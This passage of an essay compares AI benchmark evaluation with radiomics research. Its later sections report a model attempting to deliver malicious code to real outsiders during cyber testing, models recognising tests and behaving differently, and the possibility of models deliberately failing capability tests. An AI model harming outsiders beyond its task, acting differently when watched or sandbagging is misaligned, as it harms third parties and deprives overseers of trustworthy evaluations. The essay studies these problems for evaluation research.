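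Ren and colleagues argue that these correlations are high because the 12 ability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.675 with one another. But the capability score combines those 12 benchmarks, which averages out much of their noise, so anything related to ability will correlate more strongly with the score than with any single benchmark. The 70.8% figure implies that a typical ability benchmark correlates with the capability score at about √0.708, or 0.84. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, while Chatbot Arena's is well below it. Neither is what most people would think of first as a safety test. Chatbot Arena voters choose the better answer, which favours more able models.

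The result also dates from 2024, and the models were very unequal. They ranged from a version of Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, a model hundreds of times larger. A model that barely understands a question will do badly on almost any test, so a wide range of ability pushes the correlations up. If r is the correlation across all the models and someone then looks only at a group whose ability varies u times as much, the correlation becomes roughly

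ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. For MT-Bench r is 0.79. In a group of models whose ability varies only a third as much, the correlation would be about 0.39, just under the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues count as low. A buyer who is choosing among the leading models of one year is in that second position. A developer who compares this year's model with one from three years ago is in the first, and that is where safetywashing is the bigger worry.

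### A correlated benchmark can still be useful

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, because some safety problems shrink as models improve. If a model gives dangerous advice about medicines because it confuses two drugs, a more knowledgeable model will do so less often, and its users will be safer. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer such accidents, but they argue that this progress would have happened anyway, so it shouldn't be credited to safety research.

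Tumour volume predicts survival well, and the 2014 signature was a good predictor because it tracked volume. The reanalysis undermined the narrower claims that texture mattered and that the signature added much to what doctors could already measure. A safety benchmark that tracks ability may likewise correctly identify which model is safer in some respect while adding little to an ordinary ability test.

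The evidence on the AI side is weaker because Ren and colleagues have only correlations, whereas Welch and colleagues ran an experiment in which they removed the texture and found that the score stayed the same. A high correlation could have another cause. The companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, in which case ability and safety would rise together even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. A low correlation also proves little, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark of pure noise would have a correlation of about zero with everything.

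### Benchmarks that share a name

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Bean and colleagues, whose review of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks was mainly about construct validity, use intelligence as an example. A model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, the score may be irrelevant or misleading. They warn that tests whose tasks are only weakly related to the quality they are named after can misdirect research and leave policy without solid evidence.

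In the best recent test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for ability. They used two ideas that psychologists have relied on since the 1950s. Two tests that measure the same trait should rank people, or here models, in much the same order, and those rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a test of something else.

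Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated only weakly with each other. Among ability benchmarks, though, a reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice with an exact answer key, correlated more strongly than benchmarks on the same subject. This seems similar to a radiomic feature that depends more on the scanner than on the tumour.

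The weak agreement among safety benchmarks limits how far the safetywashing argument applies. If two safety benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.79 with ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other should be about 0.79², or 0.62. Benchmarks that agree only weakly therefore can't all track ability that closely. Some do, but Ren and colleagues had found it hard to predict which. Among the others, two tests called "bias" may be measuring different things. Desai and colleagues stress that this can be legitimate, because the word covers several distinct problems. They treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, not as proof that it is invalid.

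One benchmark, BBQ, does seem to have a fault similar to the 2014 signature's. It asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes involving people from different social groups. In some scenes the text gives the answer, and in others the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model can answer wrongly because it relies on a stereotype or because it misreads the scene, and the accuracy score counts both errors alike. For each suspect benchmark, Desai and colleagues took its average correlation with benchmarks for another quality and subtracted its average correlation with benchmarks for the same quality. For BBQ accuracy, the difference suggested that the score measures reasoning rather than bias. Burnell and colleagues, whom they cite, had found the same thing in 2023 with a different method.

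When companies release a model, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they report. A model with better reading comprehension would score higher on BBQ even if it were just as biased.

### Negative controls for AI evaluators

Other fields have close equivalents to scrambling a scan. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) suggests training a cancer detector on only the empty background of microscope slides. The model should fail, and if it succeeds, the slides from cancer patients must differ from the others in some way unrelated to cancer, such as coming from a different hospital or scanner.

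For a multiple-choice benchmark, the evaluator can hide the question and show the model only the answer options. With four options and 1,000 items, a model that guesses should score 25%, give or take 2.7 points. Suppose it scores 40%. If it can work out a share s of the answers from the options alone and guesses the rest, then

s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.40,

so s is 0.20. A fifth of the items do not need their questions. This does not prove that the model ignores those questions when it can see them, but a high score on those items is no longer evidence that it understood anything.

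BBQ would need a control that keeps the reading task but removes the stereotypes. An evaluator could replace the social groups with neutral ones, such as people in green coats and people in grey coats, and leave the rest of each scene unchanged. If the models ranked in nearly the same order as before, the original ranking would mostly reflect reading ability. This control is the closest equivalent to the radiomics test that shuffles the voxels inside a tumour's outline and keeps the outline unchanged.

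Graders also need controls. When Wan and colleagues compared automated graders, one flagged 32 refusals as harmful answers. Testing a grader on a batch of only refusals, where the correct rate of harm is zero, would expose that fault in a few minutes. A test of refusals should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get full marks.

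Evaluators have begun to use such controls, sometimes with uncomfortable results. For example, Noël's random-sign control for "awareness of being tested" removed the relevant information, but most of the published scores remained.

This kind of control can show that a model didn't need the supposed signal, but not what it used instead. Welch and colleagues needed a separate comparison with tumour volume to find that out. If a model does well with the questions hidden, the correct options may share some feature, such as being longer than the wrong ones, or the model may have memorised the items. Testing it the same way on new, unpublished items by the same writers can help distinguish these explanations, because the writers will probably have kept their habits but the model cannot have seen the answers.

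## What happened when results were tested elsewhere

Researchers found many of the faults described so far by reanalysing existing data. External validation, which tests a finished model on patients from elsewhere, is more direct. It can expose overfitting, leakage and dependence on one scanner, though it can miss a signature that only tracks tumour volume. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to test it on work outside the benchmark.

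### One radiomics paper in seven

*Quality of radiomics research* (Keles, Kocak and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,574 radiomics papers that earlier reviews had scored for quality. Only 14% tested their model on outside data, while 54% used a test set from the same source as the training data and 32% had no separate test set.

The papers date from 1999 to 2023, and their quality scores rose over time, so the share with external validation, meaning tests of the model outside its original data source, may be higher among recent ones. In the sample of 149 papers that contained only one negative result, 19% had external validation. *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* found it in 21% of 117 papers, and *A systematic review reporting quality of radiomics research in neuro-oncology* found it in 29% of 51 brain tumour papers.

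### How much performance fell

The best figures on how performance changes with outside data come from deep learning rather than handcrafted radiomics. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from scans. Seventy (81%) did worse on outside data. If the change of data had made no difference, about 43 would have done worse by chance.

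Most of the falls were modest. Pozzi and colleagues report a median change in AUC of −0.046. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade-press report on the review, 46.5% of the algorithms changed little and just under 5% improved by 0.05 or more. But 24% lost at least 0.10. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, found an average fall of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

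A fall of 0.046 in AUC matters more when the starting AUC is lower. Chance is an AUC of 0.50, so an algorithm that starts at 0.90 would lose about 12% of its advantage over chance, while a signature that starts at 0.70 would lose 23%.

These averages cover only models with published tests elsewhere. A group whose model fails in a second hospital can leave that test out of the paper, so the typical loss may be larger. Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, avoided this problem by running many combinations of features, tumour outlines and classifiers and reporting the full range of results. They trained every model on 338 of the 422 lung cancer patients behind the 2014 signature, then tested it on the other 84 and on 211 patients from a different collection.

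With the most extreme results excluded, the average AUC was lower in the second collection by 0.05 for tumour type, 0.06 for tumour volume, 0.07 for two-year survival and 0.08 for tumour stage. These averages cover both handcrafted features and features from foundation models. The second collection also had a different mix of tumours, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the losses are close to the median loss in the review by Yu and colleagues, so selective publication has probably not distorted that figure badly.

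Individual models can do much worse than the average. Pozzi and colleagues describe a signature that uses PET scans to predict where a head-and-neck cancer will return after a second course of radiotherapy. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each of the two outcome groups) fell from 84.5% in the original report to 70% in an independent group of patients. The signature therefore lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, which would give 50%.

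When the researchers adjusted the cut-off for the new patients, balanced accuracy recovered to 78%. More than half the loss therefore came from a misplaced cut-off, which a constant offset between scanners could cause. However, if they chose the new cut-off using the same patients they tested it on, the 78% is somewhat too high.

A model can rank patients fairly well and still classify them badly if its cut-off is in the wrong place. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT* compared methods for predicting from a CT scan whether a throat cancer is linked to HPV, which usually means a better prognosis. On outside patients, handcrafted features had an AUC of 0.549, and the best neural network had an AUC of 0.700. The network identified 91% of the HPV-positive patients, but only 47% of all its answers were right, so it must have wrongly labelled more than half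 of the HPV-negative patients as positive.

The loss was smaller for models that predict whether treatment before surgery will eliminate an oesophageal tumour. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a review of these models, reports that they identified 77% of the complete responses in internal tests and 73% in external ones. The external figure has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 81%, so there may have been no loss. But between 2019 and 2026 the internal AUCs rose slightly while the external ones gradually fell, as one would expect if researchers were getting better at fitting their own data.

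### Predicting MGMT methylation from MRI

The claim that MRI scans can show methylation of the MGMT gene in glioblastoma had promising first results and was later re-tested in large studies. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour that doctors treat with temozolomide, a drug that damages the tumour's DNA. The MGMT gene makes a protein that repairs this damage, but in some tumours chemical tags called methyl groups silence the gene, and the drug works better. Doctors check for this methylation in tissue from surgery or a biopsy. If an MRI scan could show it, they would know before operating, and patients whose tumours are hard to reach might avoid a biopsy.

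The early results were very good. In 2016 Korfiatis and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.85 in 155 patients, using four texture features from one type of MRI image. In 2018 Li and colleagues used scans from several centres and reported an AUC of 0.88 in a validation group of 60 patients.

In 2021 BraTS, an annual public competition in brain tumour imaging, asked teams to predict MGMT methylation. The organisers released scans and methylation results for 585 patients and withheld the results for the test patients. More than a thousand teams entered, and the winner's AUC was about 0.62. Luck probably raised even that figure somewhat, because it was the best of so many.

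In *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) then added 400 patients from Seoul National University Hospital. They trained and tested 420 neural networks, varying the design, the type of MRI image, the training data and the random starting point. The AUCs of 252 networks (60%) did not differ significantly from chance. They also tested the contest's winning model on the Seoul patients, and its AUC was 0.562. If half of those patients had methylated tumours, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.62. Kim and colleagues concluded that MRI scans taken before surgery may not reveal methylation at all.

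Saeed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after trying a wide range of neural networks on the 585 contest patients.

Chance in a small test cannot explain the gap. With 30 patients in each group, an AUC of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so a model whose true AUC was 0.56 would almost never score that high in a single fair test. Flexible analysis, leakage and publishing only the best results could all have contributed, but nobody has established how much each did. Calibration would have been another useful check, but according to Pozzi and colleagues, a review of 26 studies of MGMT prediction found that only two reported it, while all 26 reported an AUC or accuracy.

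There may still be a weak signal. Of the 420 networks, 168 differed significantly from chance, whereas a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 21. However, the networks shared the same patients, so a quirk in those patients could have affected many of them at once. Laboratories also disagree about how much methylation makes a tumour "methylated", so some of the labels are debatable, which limits the AUC any model can reach. The re-tests used neural networks rather than the original texture signatures with their published weights. None of this makes an AUC of 0.85 believable, and a doctor could not use a model that scores 0.56 to choose a treatment.

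### Fifty-three meta-analyses, repeated

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies of the same question. *An overview of meta-analyses on radiomics* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) repeated 53 meta-analyses, which covered 497 original studies and nearly 66,000 people. All 53 gave a statistically significant result, and 47 had a p-value below one in a million.

Zhong and colleagues then graded the evidence by significance, number of participants, agreement between studies and signs of publication bias. They rated three meta-analyses as convincing, seven as highly suggestive and 43 as weak, mainly because the weak ones had too few participants.

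These are the three convincing results:

| Question | Diagnostic odds ratio | Equivalent accuracy | Confidence in the original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a low-grade glioma have a mutation in the IDH gene? (MRI) | 7.2 | 73% | Critically low |
| Is a lung infection COVID-19 or another viral pneumonia? (CT) | 26.7 | 84% | Critically low |
| Is a brain tumour a high-grade glioma or a metastasis? (MRI) | 48.8 | 87% | Low |

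The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive test in patients with the condition divided by the odds in patients without it. If a test is right equally often in both groups, with accuracy a, the ratio is

(a / (1 − a))²,

which gives the third column. The last column is the rating that Zhong and colleagues gave each original review for its methods. None of the 44 reviews they assessed rated better than "low", and 39 were "critically low". A repeated meta-analysis inherits any errors in the studies that the first one pooled, so "convincing" describes the statistics more than the underlying research. The grade also doesn't mean that anyone had taken a finished signature to a new hospital.

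Even so, the evidence that MRI scans can predict IDH status held up when Zhong and colleagues pooled it, while large re-tests of MGMT prediction came out near chance. IDH and MGMT are both molecular markers in brain tumours, and researchers looked for them with similar methods. Radiomics can evidently detect some genetic differences, but a promising AUC in a small study does little to show which ones.

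### Why there are so few retractions

Demircioğlu (2025), in *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, searched six databases and found 93 retracted publications that matched the term "radiomics". Only 20 were original studies that computed a large number of radiomic features. The databases averaged 6.7 retractions per 10,000 radiomics papers, compared with 7.4 in radiology as a whole. The radiomics figure is very uncertain because it ranged from 2.6 to 15.2 across databases.

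The 20 retracted papers reveal little about ordinary mistakes in radiomics. Wiley had published 16 of them, and 12 of the retractions came in 2023, when journals were withdrawing large numbers of fraudulent papers in every field. Eleven of the retraction notices used standard wording that left unclear whether the problem was misconduct or honest error. No major radiology or oncology journal seems to have retracted a radiomics paper, although these journals publish most radiomics research.

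Demircioğlu suspects that the retraction rate is too low. Earlier estimates suggest that 10–15% of radiomics papers contain methodological errors that could invalidate them. Reviewers and editors may lack the expertise to spot such errors, and a retraction can embarrass the journal. Some errors are also borderline cases. For example, normalising features on the whole dataset before splitting it is a mistake but rarely creates a false finding. A low retraction rate is therefore not evidence that the published results are sound.

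### Signatures that did hold up

Some signatures have passed a test on outside data. *Prediction of cervical cancer recurrence using textural features* covers 118 patients whose PET scans came from two scanners. The researchers built a signature on patients from one scanner, and it predicted local recurrence in patients from the other with an AUC of 0.76, significantly better than the standard PET measure of how strongly a tumour takes up the tracer. This was a harder test than most signatures get. The researchers still advised further work before moving a model between scanners, because four of their 11 features differed between the two machines even in the liver, their reference tissue.

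*Development and External Validation of a PET Radiomic Model* used two groups of patients with head-and-neck cancer who had taken the drug afatinib before surgery. The researchers trained a survival model on each group and tested it on the other. Radiomics predicted survival better than clinical information did, and combining the two worked best. But the groups had only 20 and 34 patients, so the result is weak evidence until it is repeated.

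A signature can also replicate but add almost nothing to a clinical model. Pozzi and colleagues cite a study of radiotherapy for prostate cancer in which radiomics raised the C-index of a clinical model from 0.69 to 0.70. In advanced melanoma, CT radiomics did not improve on a simpler clinical model for predicting who would benefit from immunotherapy. In rectal cancer, radiomics did not clearly improve on clinical models for predicting whether treatment before surgery would eliminate the tumour.

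Pozzi and colleagues nevertheless maintain that decision-grade radiomics exists, and credit it to programmes with standardised scanning at several hospitals and independent validation. Such programmes produce better evidence than a single hospital's old records. However, Pozzi and colleagues mainly cite the meta-analyses that Zhong and colleagues graded as convincing or highly suggestive. Those grades describe only the strength of an association, which is not enough to meet the six conditions for decision-grade evidence.

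### AI models on work outside the benchmark

Models have mostly ranked in the same order on new versions of old benchmarks, but these versions still consist of test items rather than real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

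The two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. But on the institute's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with benchmark scores, so the models' 65% does not show a drop in performance as the PET signature's 70% did. The standard was demanding, and work that falls short of it can still save time. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks came from a single research institute, and another employer might have ranked the models differently.

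Epoch AI also reported that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A benchmark item with one correct answer seldom tests for these weaknesses, because its writer has already decided what matters. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who uses an LLM judge to grade such tasks.

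Models can be unreliable even on simple questions. Google researchers (Kelly et al., November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

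Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is

0.97⁵ = 0.86.

A stricter rule with more tries would lower the score even if the model stayed the same. The lower score is still the relevant one for someone who plans to use a model thousands of times without checking its answers. Kelly et al. argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. A model's reliability on written questions is therefore a poor guide to its reliability with images.

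### Repeating published results with commercial models

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined whether results that depend on commercial language models could be reproduced. Of 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 could be made to run properly.

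Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a budget of $500 per study. They counted a published figure as reproducible if it lay within the range that covered 95% of their own results. None of the five studies passed on every figure. Two passed on most of their figures, and three failed on most or all. These are some examples:

| Task and measure | Published | Range in reruns |
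|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python, share that worked | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating programs from Go, share that worked | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Summarising PHP code, quality score | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 |
| Detecting security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
| Sorting log messages from one system, accuracy | 0.968 | 0.971–0.990 |

Unstable results could pass more easily. The security study's precision, the share of flagged programs that really had a flaw, passed because it varied by nearly 30 points from run to run. The log-sorting figure failed by 0.003 because it varied so little between reruns, though for practical purposes it is the more reproducible of the two.

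The translation results are much more serious, since a method that works four times in five is very different from one that works half the time. In the study of code summaries, the conclusion itself changed. The original researchers had proposed adding extra information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java but made summaries of Python and PHP code worse.

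It is hard to tell whether the original results were wrong, because several of the papers did not specify the exact version of the model and Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to rebuild missing parts of the software. A difference in either the model or the software could explain a changed score. The summary study, for instance, may have used an older version of GPT-3.5 that responded better to the longer prompts. In that case, the original finding was true, but it is of little use now because that version no longer exists.

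Five studies are also too few to estimate how often such findings fail, and all five used models that are now old. The more important finding is that few of the 85 papers could be checked at all. Of these, 35 provided no code or data, another 15 provided too little to reconstruct the study, and eight did not name the model. At least four of the 18 more promising studies used models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

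### A second opinion on a safety claim

Outsiders can't reproduce a safety claim as easily as a benchmark score, because much of the evidence is inside the company, but they can review the evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

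METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

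The reason a model's risk is low affects what to expect from the next model. If safeguards and training keep the risk low, a more capable model with the same protections might also be safe, but if limited ability keeps it low, the risk will rise as models improve, even if nothing else changes. As with the 2014 radiomic signature, the result can be correct and the explanation wrong, and a developer may discover this only after it has released a more capable model.

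## Where AI evaluation differs from radiomics

Radiomic signatures and AI scores can go wrong in many of the same ways, but they measure very different things. Some claims about AI, such as that a model has proved a theorem, are much safer than any claim in radiomics because others can check the proof. Other claims about AI are weaker than those in radiomics, partly because developers can train a model to do well on the test used to evaluate it.

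### When one result is enough

Some claims about AI need only one result, whereas showing that a radiomic signature works always takes many patients. If a signature classifies one patient as high-risk and that patient dies within a year, the prediction may have been correct by chance.

In October 2026, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst cases, for some fixed number c above zero. The model found an algorithm that takes roughly

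exp(n / √log n)

steps. With 1,000 variables the exponent is about 0.38n, and with a trillion it is about 0.19n. The multiplier keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, which is all a refutation requires.

The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a complete proof as one that relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for unproved steps. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

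Most of the faults in radiomics can't affect a model's proof of an open problem. Such a result involves no sample of test items and no LLM judge. Contamination can't explain it, because nobody had published the answer. The proof is also just as valid if the model failed many times before finding it.

However, the proof shows only that the model could do this at least once. Estimating how often the model solves such problems, or how much computing it needs, still requires a sample. Few tasks also have such a strict checker. When researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, many program repairs that had passed turned out to be wrong.

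### Quick reruns and large gains

Anyone with access to a public model can rerun most benchmarks within hours or days. Checking a radiomics signature for two-year survival is harder because it requires other patients with at least two years of follow-up, and most radiomics groups keep their data private.

AI evaluators also often look for much larger differences than radiomics researchers did. Adding the 2014 signature to tumour volume raised the C-index in lung cancer by only 0.02, while the margin of error in Shi and colleagues' retest was about 0.07. Comparing two models on the same patients narrows the margin, but 0.02 is still a small gain.

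GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the multiple-choice test MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the margin of error on each score is less than 1 point. Even if the margin were ten times larger because some questions are related to each other, the gain of 42.5 points would far exceed it. Differences in prompts and some contamination may have contributed, but are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

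Gains shrink as models approach a benchmark's maximum score. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining many benchmarks, on a scale that sets GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives scores of 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Gemini's 12-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, is much larger than that uncertainty, but its 4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, is about the same size. It is therefore much safer to claim that new models are better than old ones than to claim that a particular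 new model is best.

### Training towards the test

Publishing a radiomic signature doesn't change tumours, so researchers can test it again years later. Its predictions might stop coming true if doctors gave high-risk patients stronger treatment, but hardly any signatures are in use. By contrast, AI developers can train a model towards a particular score on an evaluation, and a recent dispute shows they may have reasons to aim for a bad one.

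The dispute concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. For a single word, it is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

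Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks, which are summarised in a Chinese technology news report (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). One is that a developer could, with almost no effort or expense, change its training so that the measure got worse while the model stayed just as capable.

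A model's perplexity can change even when its top choice for the next word stays the same. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 80%, and its developer flattens the probabilities so that the word gets 60% but is still the top choice. The perplexity for that word rises from 1.25 to 1.67, yet anyone who always takes the top choice gets the same text. An auditor could undo this crude change fairly easily, but a change made during training would be harder to find.

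Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning trains the model to solve problems. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index of overall ability that Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 had better perplexity than o3 but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less able model first. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that models with the same perplexity still gained ability 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov, the paper's author, thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

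Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Kaplan recommends also tracking finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring these would require ordinary evaluations, which developers can also train models to score well on.

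### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a tumour looks the same whether a scan is for research or for treatment.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks when the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organisations. AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how often eight models would attack an outsider. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report these results:

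| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also included the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

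Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. A model that treats its target as imaginary may do things it wouldn't do to a real person, so the 32% could be too high. But the attacks were outside the assigned task, and in the July incident Mythos 5 had described its real target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

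Written reasoning is an imperfect measure of whether a model recognizes a test, because the model may recognize it without writing so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, although the question may have suggested the answer. Measuring recognition from a model's activations has been even less reliable so far.

### Models that change before anyone repeats the result

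AI evaluations can be rerun quickly only while the model is available. Shi and colleagues could return to the 2014 signature's scans five years later, but when Angermeir and colleagues set out in 2025 to rerun papers from 2024, some of the models they needed were no longer available. Downloadable models are an exception, since anyone can keep a copy.

A result can also go out of date while the model is still available. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and April 2026. Where they could compare scores, the median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of testing, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

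That figure is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a score for the model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have exaggerated the gap, or researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. If a paper tests an old, cheap model and reports that AI cannot diagnose some disease, the finding may be accurate for that model but wrong for the models doctors can use by the time they read the paper. In radiomics, scanners improve too, but the link between tumour size and survival changes much more slowly than AI models do.

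### Lower bounds and absences

A capability test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that solves a problem without having seen the answer has the ability to solve it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few tokens. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation.

Small handicaps can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine parts of the setup each cost a model 5% of its performance, it keeps

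0.95⁹ = 0.63

of what it could do, and if each costs 10%, it keeps 0.39. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, although in practice a strength in one part can make up for a weakness in another.

A model could also fail deliberately. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't set an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a more able model can give exactly the answers of a less able one, just as a student who knows the material can fail an exam on purpose. This argument shows that hiding abilities is possible, not that current models often do it. But a developer who cites only failed tests as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the model tried.

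Safety claims usually assert an absence of this sort. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. It mentions a model that people discovered, only after its release, would give instructions for building bombs if asked in Morse code. Tests can also overestimate risk. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, partly because they usually test one tool at a time rather than the whole process of making a weapon.

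As models improve, it also becomes harder to show that they lack a capability. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, points out that companies justify releases partly by setting upper bounds on the risk. A hard test can support such a bound only while the model fails it.

A clean result and a failure also carry different amounts of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares them by asking how well each separates an unacceptable rate of harm from a rate half as high. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000 and a tester makes 400 independent attempts. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate, but only by a factor of

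(0.99995 / 0.9999)⁴⁰⁰ = 1.02.

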